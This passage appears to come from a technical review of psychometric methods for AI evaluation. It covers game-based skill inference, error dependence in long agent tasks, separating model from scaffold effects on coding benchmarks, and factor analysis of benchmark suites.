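*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* (2025) separates them. Its data come from TextArena, a platform where language models and people play text-based games, from board games to bluffing and negotiation. *TextArena* (2025) assigns each game up to five skills, such as persuasion or spatial thinking. The framework instead infers skills from the results of about 38,000 two-player matches in 30 games between 57 models, with some human players.

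The framework's model has two parts. The first measures reliability by whether a match ends prematurely, for example because a player runs out of time or keeps making invalid moves. The second measures proficiency by who wins, or whether there is a draw, if the match reaches a proper end.

Suppose that two agents play opponents who never break down, and that there are no draws:

| | Finishes validly | Wins when it finishes | Win rate |
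|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Agent B | 96% | 50% | 48% |

When a win rate is the product of two skills, the win rate alone usually can't reveal either one, but here the match records show which games ended early, so both can be estimated. The developer of agent A should work on reducing its invalid moves and timeouts, which could raise its win rate to as much as 80%. Perfect reliability would raise agent B's win rate only to 50%. The 80% is optimistic, however. If agent A tends to break down in long, complicated games, the games it finishes are the easier ones, and it would win fewer of the rest.

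Both parts of the framework draw on the same small set of underlying skills. A simple way to write the second part, ignoring draws, is to extend the Bradley–Terry model:

logit P(i beats j at game g) = a_g·(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here a_g contains the loadings of game g. If the tactician with skills (2, 0) plays the communicator with skills (0, 2), the tactician wins 88% of the time at a game that needs only tactics and 12% of the time at one that needs only communication. At a game that needs both equally, each wins half the time. The first part of the model can apply different loadings to the same skills. For instance, keeping track of the board may help an agent both avoid invalid moves and win. Reliability and proficiency are therefore outcomes that may depend on some of the same component skills, and are not necessarily component skills themselves.

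The learned skills also predict performance outside the games, including how well a model solves mathematical problems, which suggests that they reflect more than habits specific to TextArena. This is weaker evidence that the skills are distinct. Stronger models tend to be better at both games and mathematics, so even a single overall game rating would probably predict mathematics to some extent. Stronger evidence would require the several-skill profile to predict mathematics better than that rating does. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) works in the other direction, using latent factors from ordinary benchmarks to predict how models rank at six games. But it covers only 13 models, so quite different combinations of factors might fit the rankings about equally well.

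### When one failure leads to another

These models normally assume local independence, which means that, given an agent's abilities, its success on one item doesn't change its chance of success on another. Under this assumption, an agent with a 60% chance on each of two tasks should pass both 36% of the time. But if the second task needs a file that the agent creates in the first, and is trivial once the file exists, the agent passes both tasks 60% of the time and fails both 40% of the time.

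An analyst who treats these as two separate items counts one result twice, which makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is. A multidimensional model might also account for the connection between them by adding a "skill" that only reflects the shared file.

Analysts usually test for local independence with a statistic called Q3. They subtract the model's prediction from each result and check whether the differences are correlated between pairs of items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports low correlations on ordinary benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where models choose the best ending for a passage, the average correlation was 0.004, and only about 1% of pairs exceeded 0.20. Since some correlations arise by chance, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets its threshold by simulating data in which local independence holds exactly. It applies the test to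 criteria that a judge scores on the same piece of work, where dependence is a more obvious risk.

The independence assumption looks much less safe for the steps of a long agent task. If steps were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the probability of completing N steps without error would be pᴺ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that gets 99% of steps right would then have less than a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without error.

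Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two areas, where every step had a label, the step after a wrong one was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake.

Dependence this strong changes what a success rate implies about individual steps. Suppose 5% of an agent's steps are wrong on average. If errors were independent, 36% of its 20-step runs would be flawless. If a step were 12 times as likely to be wrong after an error as after a correct step, 51% would be, because the same number of errors would be concentrated in fewer runs.

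Some of the association probably comes from task difficulty. Every step of a hard task is more error-prone, so errors would cluster in hard tasks even if none of them caused another. Experiments can rule out this explanation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one where researchers supplied the necessary knowledge and plans, then inserted wrong outputs into a model's history, and the model's later accuracy fell. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this effect self-conditioning. It estimates from a manual review of failed runs that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store.

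One response is to include what the agent did during the run in the model. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses a summary of the agent's actions to adjust the item's difficulty and discrimination for that agent. This may help to select informative tasks, which is the paper's purpose, but it's risky when the goal is to measure skill. If an agent breaks its own code and the model then rates the task as harder, part of the agent's weakness is counted as task difficulty.

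A simpler solution is to treat the whole task as one item and start each task in a fresh environment, so that errors can spread within a task but not to the next one. This protects the estimate of overall ability (for an agent, the ability of a language model together with its scaffold), but it loses what individual steps might have shown about planning or memory. Repeated attempts at a task may not be independent either. The model in *CWE-bench* treats an agent's four attempts at a task as independent, but an agent that happens to know the software involved may pass all four, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

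## Separating the model from its scaffold

An item response model estimates the combined ability of an agent's language model and its scaffold. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, stores what has happened so far and controls when it retries. Changing the scaffold can make a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, an agent succeeds if its changes to the code pass hidden tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 168 of the issues in its worst scaffold and 317 in its best, a gap of 29.8 percentage points. By comparison, the top thirty agents on the leaderboard were only 8.8 points apart.

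Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, writes an agent's ability as the sum of three effects:

ability of model m in scaffold s = μₘ + γₛ + δₘₛ

Here μₘ is the effect of the model, γₛ the effect of the scaffold and δₘₛ the effect of the particular pair. Their sum replaces θ in the one-ability model, so all three effects are in logits. If the model's effect is 1.0, the scaffold's is 0.5 and the pair's is −0.3, the agent's ability is 1.2, and it solves a task of difficulty 0 about 77% of the time. The pair effect is the difference between the agent's ability and the sum of its model and scaffold effects. If every pair effect were zero, model and scaffold would be separable on the logit scale.

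### The split on SWE-bench Verified

Bulut fitted this formula to 166 public runs, each containing one submitted agent's results on all 500 tasks. The estimated variance was 1.66 for the model effects (53% of the total), 1.19 for the scaffold effects (38%) and 0.29 for the pair effects (9%). These percentages are shares of the variation between agents, not of any one agent's successes.

The 38% is hard to trust, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. Suppose that a leaderboard contains just these two abilities, in logits:

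| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | no run |
| Model B | no run | 0.0 |

The 1-logit gap between the agents could come entirely from model A being better, entirely from scaffold X being better, or from scaffold X being 2 logits better while model A is 1 logit worse. All three explanations fit the table exactly, so the effects of model and scaffold are confounded. Testing both agents on more tasks wouldn't show how much of the gap comes from each effect.

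Now suppose model A also runs in scaffold Y, where its ability is 0.8. Using scaffold X instead of Y then raises model A's ability by 0.2 logits, and model A is 0.8 logits better than model B in scaffold Y. Running model B in scaffold X would test whether the model and scaffold effects are additive. If there are no pair effects, its ability there should be 0.2. A design that includes every combination of model and scaffold is called fully crossed.

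Statistical software will report a split even when the data can't determine one. Bulut's method assumes that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution, and estimates the variances from the whole leaderboard. If a run is the only evidence about both its model and its scaffold, the method divides the run's distance from the average in proportion to those variances. For a run 1 logit above average, it would assign about 0.53 logits to the model, 0.38 to the scaffold and 0.09 to the pair, whichever was responsible.

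### Runs in which models and scaffolds cross

To find better evidence, Bulut removed every run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, and repeated this until no such runs remained. That left 35 runs covering 10 models and 10 scaffolds. Bulut also analyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. In that benchmark's data, 29 of the 55 models appear in more than one scaffold.

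| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The crossed part of SWE-bench Verified is small, so the shares estimated from it are uncertain. The 95% intervals are 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the scaffold.

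The model's share rose from 53% to 81% mostly because the estimated differences between the remaining models are larger. The model variance rose from 1.66 to 5.11, while the scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average still adds 0.92 logits, enough to raise an agent's success rate on a task from 50% to 72%.

Pair effects are smaller, but a formula without them fits significantly worse on both benchmarks. For example, a scaffold from the software company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best average result among the crossed runs (53%) and GPT-4o one of its worst (26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds). Six of the nine such interactions that Liu and colleagues tested were significant, and in some of these the better scaffold for one model was the worse one for another. Changes in which of two models does better are rarer.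 When Bulut compared pairs of models in the same two scaffolds, their order changed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps. We would expect this if models differ more than scaffolds do.

Since most pairs have only one run, the pair variance includes differences in scaffold version, number of attempts and luck as well as true interaction. For example, EPAM submitted its scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and the runs solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The scaffold may have changed between submissions, even though the names stayed the same.

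Teams also choose their models and scaffolds together. A team that can afford the best model may have better engineers, so even the crossed runs don't establish the effect of swapping one scaffold for another.

### Predicting untested pairs

If the split is useful, it should predict how a model will do in an untried scaffold. Bulut hid a fifth of the SWE-bench Verified runs at a time and predicted them from the rest. For the 36 hidden runs whose model and scaffold both appeared elsewhere, but never together, the estimated scaffold effects did not improve the predictions. The predicted success rate was off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 when using the average of the same model's other runs and 19.3 when using the average of all the other runs.

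They helped slightly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the error for 102 such runs was 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the model's average. When only the model or only the scaffold had appeared before, the error was about 11 points on both benchmarks.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 also allows a more direct check of the model effects, because its developers ran many models in one fixed scaffold, Terminus 2. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) used an additive formula with a model effect and a scaffold effect but no pair effect. The model effects they estimated from runs in all scaffolds had a correlation of 0.974 with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2 alone.

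Ge and colleagues caution that this may be so high because the data barely constrain the formula. The average model appeared in only about three scaffolds, Terminus 2 and two others. In a related analysis of four benchmarks, 46 of 72 scaffolds appeared only once. The effect of a scaffold that appears once can be set to fit its single run exactly, so that run can't test the additive formula. These scaffolds tended to get high ratings if their one model was strong and low ratings if it was weak.

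The check was also partly circular, since the Terminus 2 runs helped determine the model effects. Bulut removed those runs before estimating the effects and still found a correlation of 0.95 for 25 models. This is good evidence that the split separates strong models from weak ones. It is weaker evidence that the split ranks models of similar strength correctly, because their order could change without lowering the correlation much.

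The additive formula may also become less accurate. Ge and colleagues warn that model and scaffold effects may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialized scaffolds. In *DCAS* (2026), every fine-tuned model lost performance in at least one scaffold it hadn't trained with.

### Varying both by design

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) avoided the confounding in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* by testing each of three models in both scaffolds, with more than 25,000 runs in total. Their framework, Corral, gives agents tasks from eight scientific domains, such as simulating molecules and identifying the ions in a solution. In the ReAct scaffold, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text. In the tool-calling scaffold, it makes the calls in a structured format that software can read directly.

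Scaffold choice accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in success, and the models' reasoning ability, which the researchers measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4%. They conclude that the model determines performance and that the scaffold contributes little. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Bulut's, because the total here includes differences between tasks.

But their statistical analysis had no term for particular pairs, even though a crossed design makes it possible to estimate one. An average of their published scores, with equal weight for each of the 17 combinations of domain and difficulty, suggests that this matters:

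| | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

Changing the scaffold makes little difference to the first two models, but it moves GPT-OSS-120B from a distant last place to second. In the domain where agents build model surfaces for catalyst research, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with tool calling, while Claude scored 100% with both.

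Formatting probably explains part of this. Malformed output, such as missing closing tags in ReAct, appeared in 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs but only 0.5% of Claude's. A developer who saw only the 4% might try to make the model better at chemistry when it mainly needed a different way to call its tools.

The 1.5% also applies only to the two scaffolds in the experiment, both simple. Ríos-García and colleagues did not test separate planners, retrieval of earlier results or teams of agents, any of which could have a larger effect.

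### When a scaffold helps weak models more

Suppose that a scaffold catches and corrects certain errors. A weak model makes many of them, so the scaffold raises its ability from −1 to 1. A strong model makes hardly any, and its ability stays at 2. The best additive fit to these four abilities credits the scaffold with 1 logit for both models. On a task of difficulty 0, the success rates would be:

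| | Actual, without and with the scaffold | Additive fit, without and with the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 27%, 73% | 38%, 62% |
| Strong model | 88%, 88% | 82%, 92% |

The developer of the strong model would expect the scaffold to more than halve the model's failures but would get no improvement, while the developer of the weak model would underestimate the gain by nearly half. The scaffold's estimated effect would also depend on which models people ran in it, so the scaffold would look better on a leaderboard of mostly weak models.

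Pair effects can capture this mismatch for agents that have already taken the test. But Bulut's method treats these effects as random and estimates the effect for an untested pair as zero, so it would not predict that the next weak model will gain more than the next strong one.

Equal gains in logits are smaller in percentage points near 100%, so a larger percentage-point gain is not enough to show this pattern. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3's success rate ranged from 96.0% to 97.7% across three scaffolds, and the success rate of Inkling, a weaker model, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Inkling's range is more than four times as wide in percentage points, but only about 1.3 times as wide in logits (0.72 against 0.57).

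It isn't always the weaker models that depend more on the scaffold, either. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds, having predicted that the stronger models would be less sensitive. On the easier tasks, the best and worst scaffolds were 23 points apart for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 4 to 13 points apart for three frontier models. On the harder tasks, however, the largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. (One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may account for some of the gaps.)

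An alternative to the plain sum gives each model its own sensitivity to the scaffold, λₘ, so that ability becomes μₘ + λₘγₛ. Ge and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified and found that it predicted hidden results no better than the plain sum. This is weak evidence against the idea that models differ in sensitivity, because the test could hardly distinguish between formulas. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the plain sum scored 0.939, and a formula that used only the larger of the two effects scored 0.937. Most of the accuracy probably came from knowing which tasks were hard.

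Distinguishing these formulas will require more scaffolds per model. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability was 0.148 for Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test with 300 tasks but only two scaffolds. They calculated that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Rankings of model-and-scaffold combinations had a reliability of at least 0.935 on all nine benchmarks.

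## Factor analysis of benchmark suites

A benchmark can rank agents reliably and still mix several skills. Factor analysis looks for those skills by inferring latent variables, called factors, from the correlations between benchmark scores. It needs only one score per language model on each benchmark, which most leaderboards publish, whereas item response theory needs results on individual items.

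### The common factor model

Put every benchmark on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The common factor model writes a language model's score on benchmark j as:

xⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + uⱼ

The f's are the language model's levels on the factors, and the λ's are the benchmark's loadings. The unique part, uⱼ, includes luck, measurement error and any skill that only this benchmark requires. The formula resembles the multidimensional item response model, but its terms add up to a score instead of a logit, so it can fit badly when many models score close to 0% or 100%.

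If the factors are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the sum of the products of their loadings. For the whole table of correlations, R, this gives:

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Λ is the table of loadings. Ψ contains the variances of the unique parts. These variances affect only the diagonal of R because the model assumes that the unique parts of different benchmarks are unrelated.

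Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. The loading is 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The factor implies a correlation between the two of 0.943 × 0.768, or 0.72. A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 89% for GPQA Diamond, 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, and 75% on average across all ten benchmarks. The remaining 41% of the variance in Humanity's Last Exam may be noise, but it could also include a real skill that none of the other nine benchmarks measures.

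### Principal components

Many studies instead use principal component analysis, in which each component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. The first component uses the weights that capture as much of the total variance as possible. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Unlike factor analysis, this method does not separate out the variance unique to each benchmark, so the components also include noise and quirks of single benchmarks.

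For example, if four benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8 on one factor, every pair has a correlation of 0.64 and the factor explains 64% of the variance. The first principal component of the same data explains 73%, because it includes some of the variance unique to each benchmark. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not quite comparable.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to the scores of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks. Beyond the strongest dimension, the components and factors matched poorly, and several components depended on a single benchmark. The paper also compared the results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For 13 models, the Arena rating had a correlation of 0.73 with the average of the factor scores and 0.28 with the average of the component scores, which favors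 factors over components. A plain average of the benchmark scores did better than either, with a correlation of about 0.86.

### Choosing the number of factors

A component's eigenvalue is the variance it captures. Each benchmark contributes 1 to the total variance, so the eigenvalues for ten benchmarks add up to 10.

Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since such a component captures more variance than a single benchmark has. Suppose two map benchmarks correlate 0.64 with each other, two negotiation benchmarks do the same, and each map benchmark correlates 0.30 with each negotiation benchmark. The eigenvalues are 2.24, 1.04, 0.36 and 0.36, so the rule keeps two components. If the correlation between the two kinds were 0.35, the second eigenvalue would fall to 0.94 and the rule would keep only one component, although the structure would have hardly changed.

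The rule also becomes more lenient as the number of benchmarks grows. A component must explain more than 20% of the variance with five benchmarks, but only 2.3% with 44. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies the rule to 19 models and five benchmarks and keeps one component, which explains 90% of the variance. The other four eigenvalues add up to about 0.5, so no second component could have passed.

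With many benchmarks and few models, chance becomes the bigger problem. If 60 models had purely random scores on 44 benchmarks, roughly 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1.

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and the analyst keeps the factors whose eigenvalues come before the line levels off. In the example with eigenvalues of 2.24, 1.04, 0.36 and 0.36, the analyst would keep two factors. Real plots often have no clear bend, so analysts may disagree about where the line levels off.

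Parallel analysis replaces this judgement with a simulation. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) generates 500 random datasets with the same number of rows and columns as the real data. It keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue is higher than the first eigenvalue in 95% of the random datasets, then tests each later factor the same way and stops at the first failure.

Parallel analysis guards against factors that are only noise, but it can miss real ones because it compares the real data with random data that contain no shared skill. If one factor explains three-quarters of the variance in the real data, little is left for the others, and a small but real second factor may fail the test. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, cite an estimate that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in about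 a quarter of cases.

Different rules for choosing the number of components can also agree. For the three-ability model described earlier, Krumdick and colleagues found that one component explained almost 70% of the variance. The scree plot suggested two more, and parallel analysis allowed up to three in total. In some of their later tests, however, two abilities or more than three predicted results better than three did, so this agreement did not settle how many abilities to use.

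### Two skills, or one skill and a trade-off

After choosing the number of factors, the analyst still has to choose a rotation. The two columns below describe the same pair of benchmarks:

| | Two separate skills | One general skill plus a trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Map benchmark | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Negotiation benchmark | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, −0.57) |

In the left column, the correlation between the benchmarks is 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0. In the right column, it is 0.57 × 0.57 − 0.57 × 0.57, which is also 0. Adding more benchmarks of the same two kinds wouldn't show which description is right, because under either one, apart from rounding, two map benchmarks would correlate 0.64 and the factors would explain 64% of each benchmark's variance.

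The two columns fit the scores equally well, but a developer would draw different conclusions from them. The left column suggests that negotiation can be improved without changing tactics, while the right suggests that models differ in general skill and in a tendency to be better at maps and worse at negotiation, as if one came at the expense of the other.

Most software chooses between them with a rule called varimax, which makes the squared loadings on each factor as unequal as possible. The squared loadings on each factor are 0.64 and 0 in the left column and all 0.32 in the right, so varimax selects the left. This usually gives factors that are easier to describe, because each has a few high loadings and many near zero. But varimax would select the left column even if the right one were true. When there is a general skill, varimax tends to divide it among several factors, none of which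 looks general.

### Correlated factors and models specified in advance

Varimax is an orthogonal rotation, so it keeps the factors uncorrelated. Real skills may well be correlated, and oblique rotations allow for that.

Suppose the map benchmarks have loadings of (0.8, 0.3) and the negotiation benchmarks have loadings of (0.3, 0.8). An oblique rotation can replace these with (0.85, 0) and (0, 0.85) and a correlation of 0.66 between the factors. The implied correlations between benchmarks stay the same, but each benchmark depends on only one skill, and models that are good at one skill tend to be good at the other. An analyst could explain that tendency by adding a general factor that influences both skills, so an oblique rotation doesn't rule out a general skill either.

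In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, the first study of this kind, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used an oblique rotation to analyze 29 language models' results on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling, while language modeling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22. The fit was poor by the usual standards, as they expected with so few models, but a Bayesian method that copes better with small samples found nearly the same factors.

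The study's best evidence for separate skills comes from outside the factor analysis. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modeling (−0.50). A single general skill can't easily explain why the same kind of training is associated with higher scores on one factor and lower scores on the other. However, these are correlations across different companies' models, and nobody varied the tuning while holding the rest of the training fixed.

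The rotations so far belong to exploratory factor analysis, which lets every benchmark load on every factor. In a confirmatory model, the analyst can prevent rotation by deciding beforehand which loadings are zero, as with a Q-matrix. Fixing these zeros also makes the theory easier to refute, because the remaining loadings may not reproduce the correlations between benchmarks.

Ilić and Gignac had scores for 591 language models on 12 tests. Their first factor model assigned the tests to four abilities from a theory of human intelligence (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of specific domains) and placed a general factor above all four. It failed because some of its estimated variances were negative, which is impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.814 on an index where they required at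 least 0.95. A two-factor model scored only 0.870.

Ilić and Gignac settled on a model with a general factor that affects all 12 tests and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. They also let the unique parts of three pairs of tests correlate. This model had a fit score of 0.977, and its general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. However, they made these changes after seeing how the earlier models failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had specified the model in advance. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, so some of what the tests share may be that exam's format.

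### Why the studies disagree

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance. They kept three components because that number worked best for predicting performance on other tasks.

| Study | Data | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
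|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Balance of fit and simplicity | Three correlated factors, 82% in total |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then changes to improve fit | General factor with 65.6%, plus a narrower factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 7 benchmarks | Accuracy of predictions | Three components, the first with nearly 80% |
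| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 benchmarks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor with 75% |

The sharpest contrast is between eight factors and one, and the rules for choosing the number of factors explain some of it. If Haznitrama and colleagues had required 85% of the variance, as Maimon and colleagues did, they would have needed at least one more factor, even if it contained only noise. Kaiser's rule could have given them at most three factors, because their one factor leaves only 2.5 of the 10 units of variance and each additional factor would need more than 1. Neither rule would have produced eight factors from their ten benchmarks.

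Rotation probably matters more. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. It follows that the first principal component would explain at least 58% of the variance. After rotation, the three factors explain 33%, 31% and 17%, and no dominant factor is visible. The same calculation for Ilić and Gignac's tests, which had an average correlation of 0.73, gives at least 75%. So a study that reported three abilities and one that reported a general ability both had data with one dominant dimension. (This dimension may partly reflect scale. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), the first component rises clearly with training compute, while the second and third are almost flat.)

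The choice of benchmarks limits what any rule can find. Maimon and colleagues included summarization, dialogue, social bias and toxic comments. Haznitrama and colleagues used mostly science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, plus two benchmarks of longer agent tasks, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench. Analysts usually want at least three benchmarks for each factor, so a separate skill at agent tasks would have been hard to detect. Such a skill could be part of the unique variance, which is 30% for Terminal-Bench and 33% for τ-Bench. In the same paper, a test of visual pattern reasoning correlated only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. That result comes from at most ten models, but it suggests that the "general" factor may not extend far beyond the tests that define it.

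There is some evidence that the eight factors are stable. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models, the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. Reducing the number of factors to six or seven changed them by 43 to 60 degrees, as some skills merged or disappeared. But a sample that keeps 70% of the models will give results similar to those from the full set. They ran a harder test on a different set of benchmarks for models that turn text into numerical representations, comparing factors from separate groups of models. The first three of the six factors matched well, but the fifth and sixth differed by more than 70 degrees, close to the 90 degrees that would mean no resemblance. Some of the later factors among the eight may be equally fragile. The factor for social and ethical judgement has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most about 14% of any benchmark's variance.

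### Naming a factor

Researchers choose the names of the factors that factor analysis produces, and the names can vary widely even when the same benchmark is involved. Ilić and Gignac classified HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the ending of a passage, as a test of fluid reasoning. It loaded mainly on comprehension in Burnell and colleagues' analysis and on general language understanding in Maimon and colleagues'. In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), it is prominent in a factor named "procedural commonsense". The other two factors in that paper are quantitative reasoning and misconception resistance. The top questions for each of the three factors come largely from a different benchmark, so the factors may be little more than new names for the benchmarks.

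Maimon and colleagues had language models suggest names for the factors from descriptions of the highest-loading tasks, then refined the names by hand. Different prompts led to the same interpretations. This agreement is a useful check on the wording, but it doesn't test whether the tasks share the named skill.

A more unusual name comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first principal component explains about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, among the 12 benchmarks that matter most. "General capability" is a natural name for it. The second component has weights of both signs:

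| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Advanced mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual predictions about physics | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The analyst at Epoch AI first interpreted this component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said it reflected whether a model was Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o.

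The name "Claudiness" describes which models score highly, not what they can do. Its direction is arbitrary, so reversing every sign would give an equally good component with OpenAI's models at the top, and that component might be called "good at vision and mathematics". The component probably reflects the priorities of particular companies in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may not follow the same pattern. It isn't a component skill, because it combines several abilities that a developer could improve separately.

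The second component may not be a stable pattern. Epoch AI compared the eigenvalues with those of random data and called the second one "borderline significant". Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores, using a weighted average from the five most similar models for each. This can exaggerate a pattern by making similar models look more alike. The component matches Anthropic's well-known focus on agentic coding, which makes it more believable, but Epoch AI noticed the match only after seeing the results.

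Principal components must be at right angles to each other. Every weight in the first component is positive, so the second must contain some negative weights, whether or not any skill comes at the expense of another.

If a suite has only two benchmarks, one of agentic tasks and one of mathematics, and they are positively correlated, the weights are always (0.71, 0.71) for the first component, general capability, and (0.71, −0.71) for the second. A model that scores 1 on both benchmarks scores 1.41 on the first component and 0 on the second. If its developer raises its agentic score to 2 while its mathematics score stays at 1, its component scores rise to 2.12 and 0.71. On the second component, the model now looks "good at agentic tasks but bad at mathematics", although it is as good at mathematics as before. It is weak at mathematics only compared with a model that has the same general capability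 and scores 1.5 on both benchmarks.

The component can't show whether Anthropic gave up mathematical ability to get better agents, because an oblique rotation could describe the same scores as two positively correlated skills, with no trade-off and the Claude models further ahead on one.

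## What can produce a general factor without a general skill

Studies of benchmark suites usually find one dominant dimension. If every correlation between benchmarks is positive, the first principal component always gives every benchmark a positive weight. A general factor therefore shows only that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. That can happen for several reasons, some of which don't involve a general skill, so a general factor doesn't establish that language models differ mainly in one such skill.

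### Skills that improve over time

Suppose that tactics and communication are unrelated among agents released in the same month, but developers improve both every year. An agent's score on each skill is then the sum of a shared trend, which depends only on release date, and a part specific to that agent and skill. If the trend has a variance of 3 and the specific part has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 4. The two scores share only the trend, so their correlation is 3/4. An analyst who pooled agents from all dates would find a strong general factor, even though the two skills are unrelated among agents of the same age.

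The correlation also depends on how long a period the data cover. Halving the range of release dates cuts the trend's variance to a quarter, from 3 to 0.75, which lowers the correlation to 0.75/1.75, or 0.43.

Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so the categories made little difference. However, Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested affects the correlations. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task agents can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ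 from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks may also have as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are imprecise.

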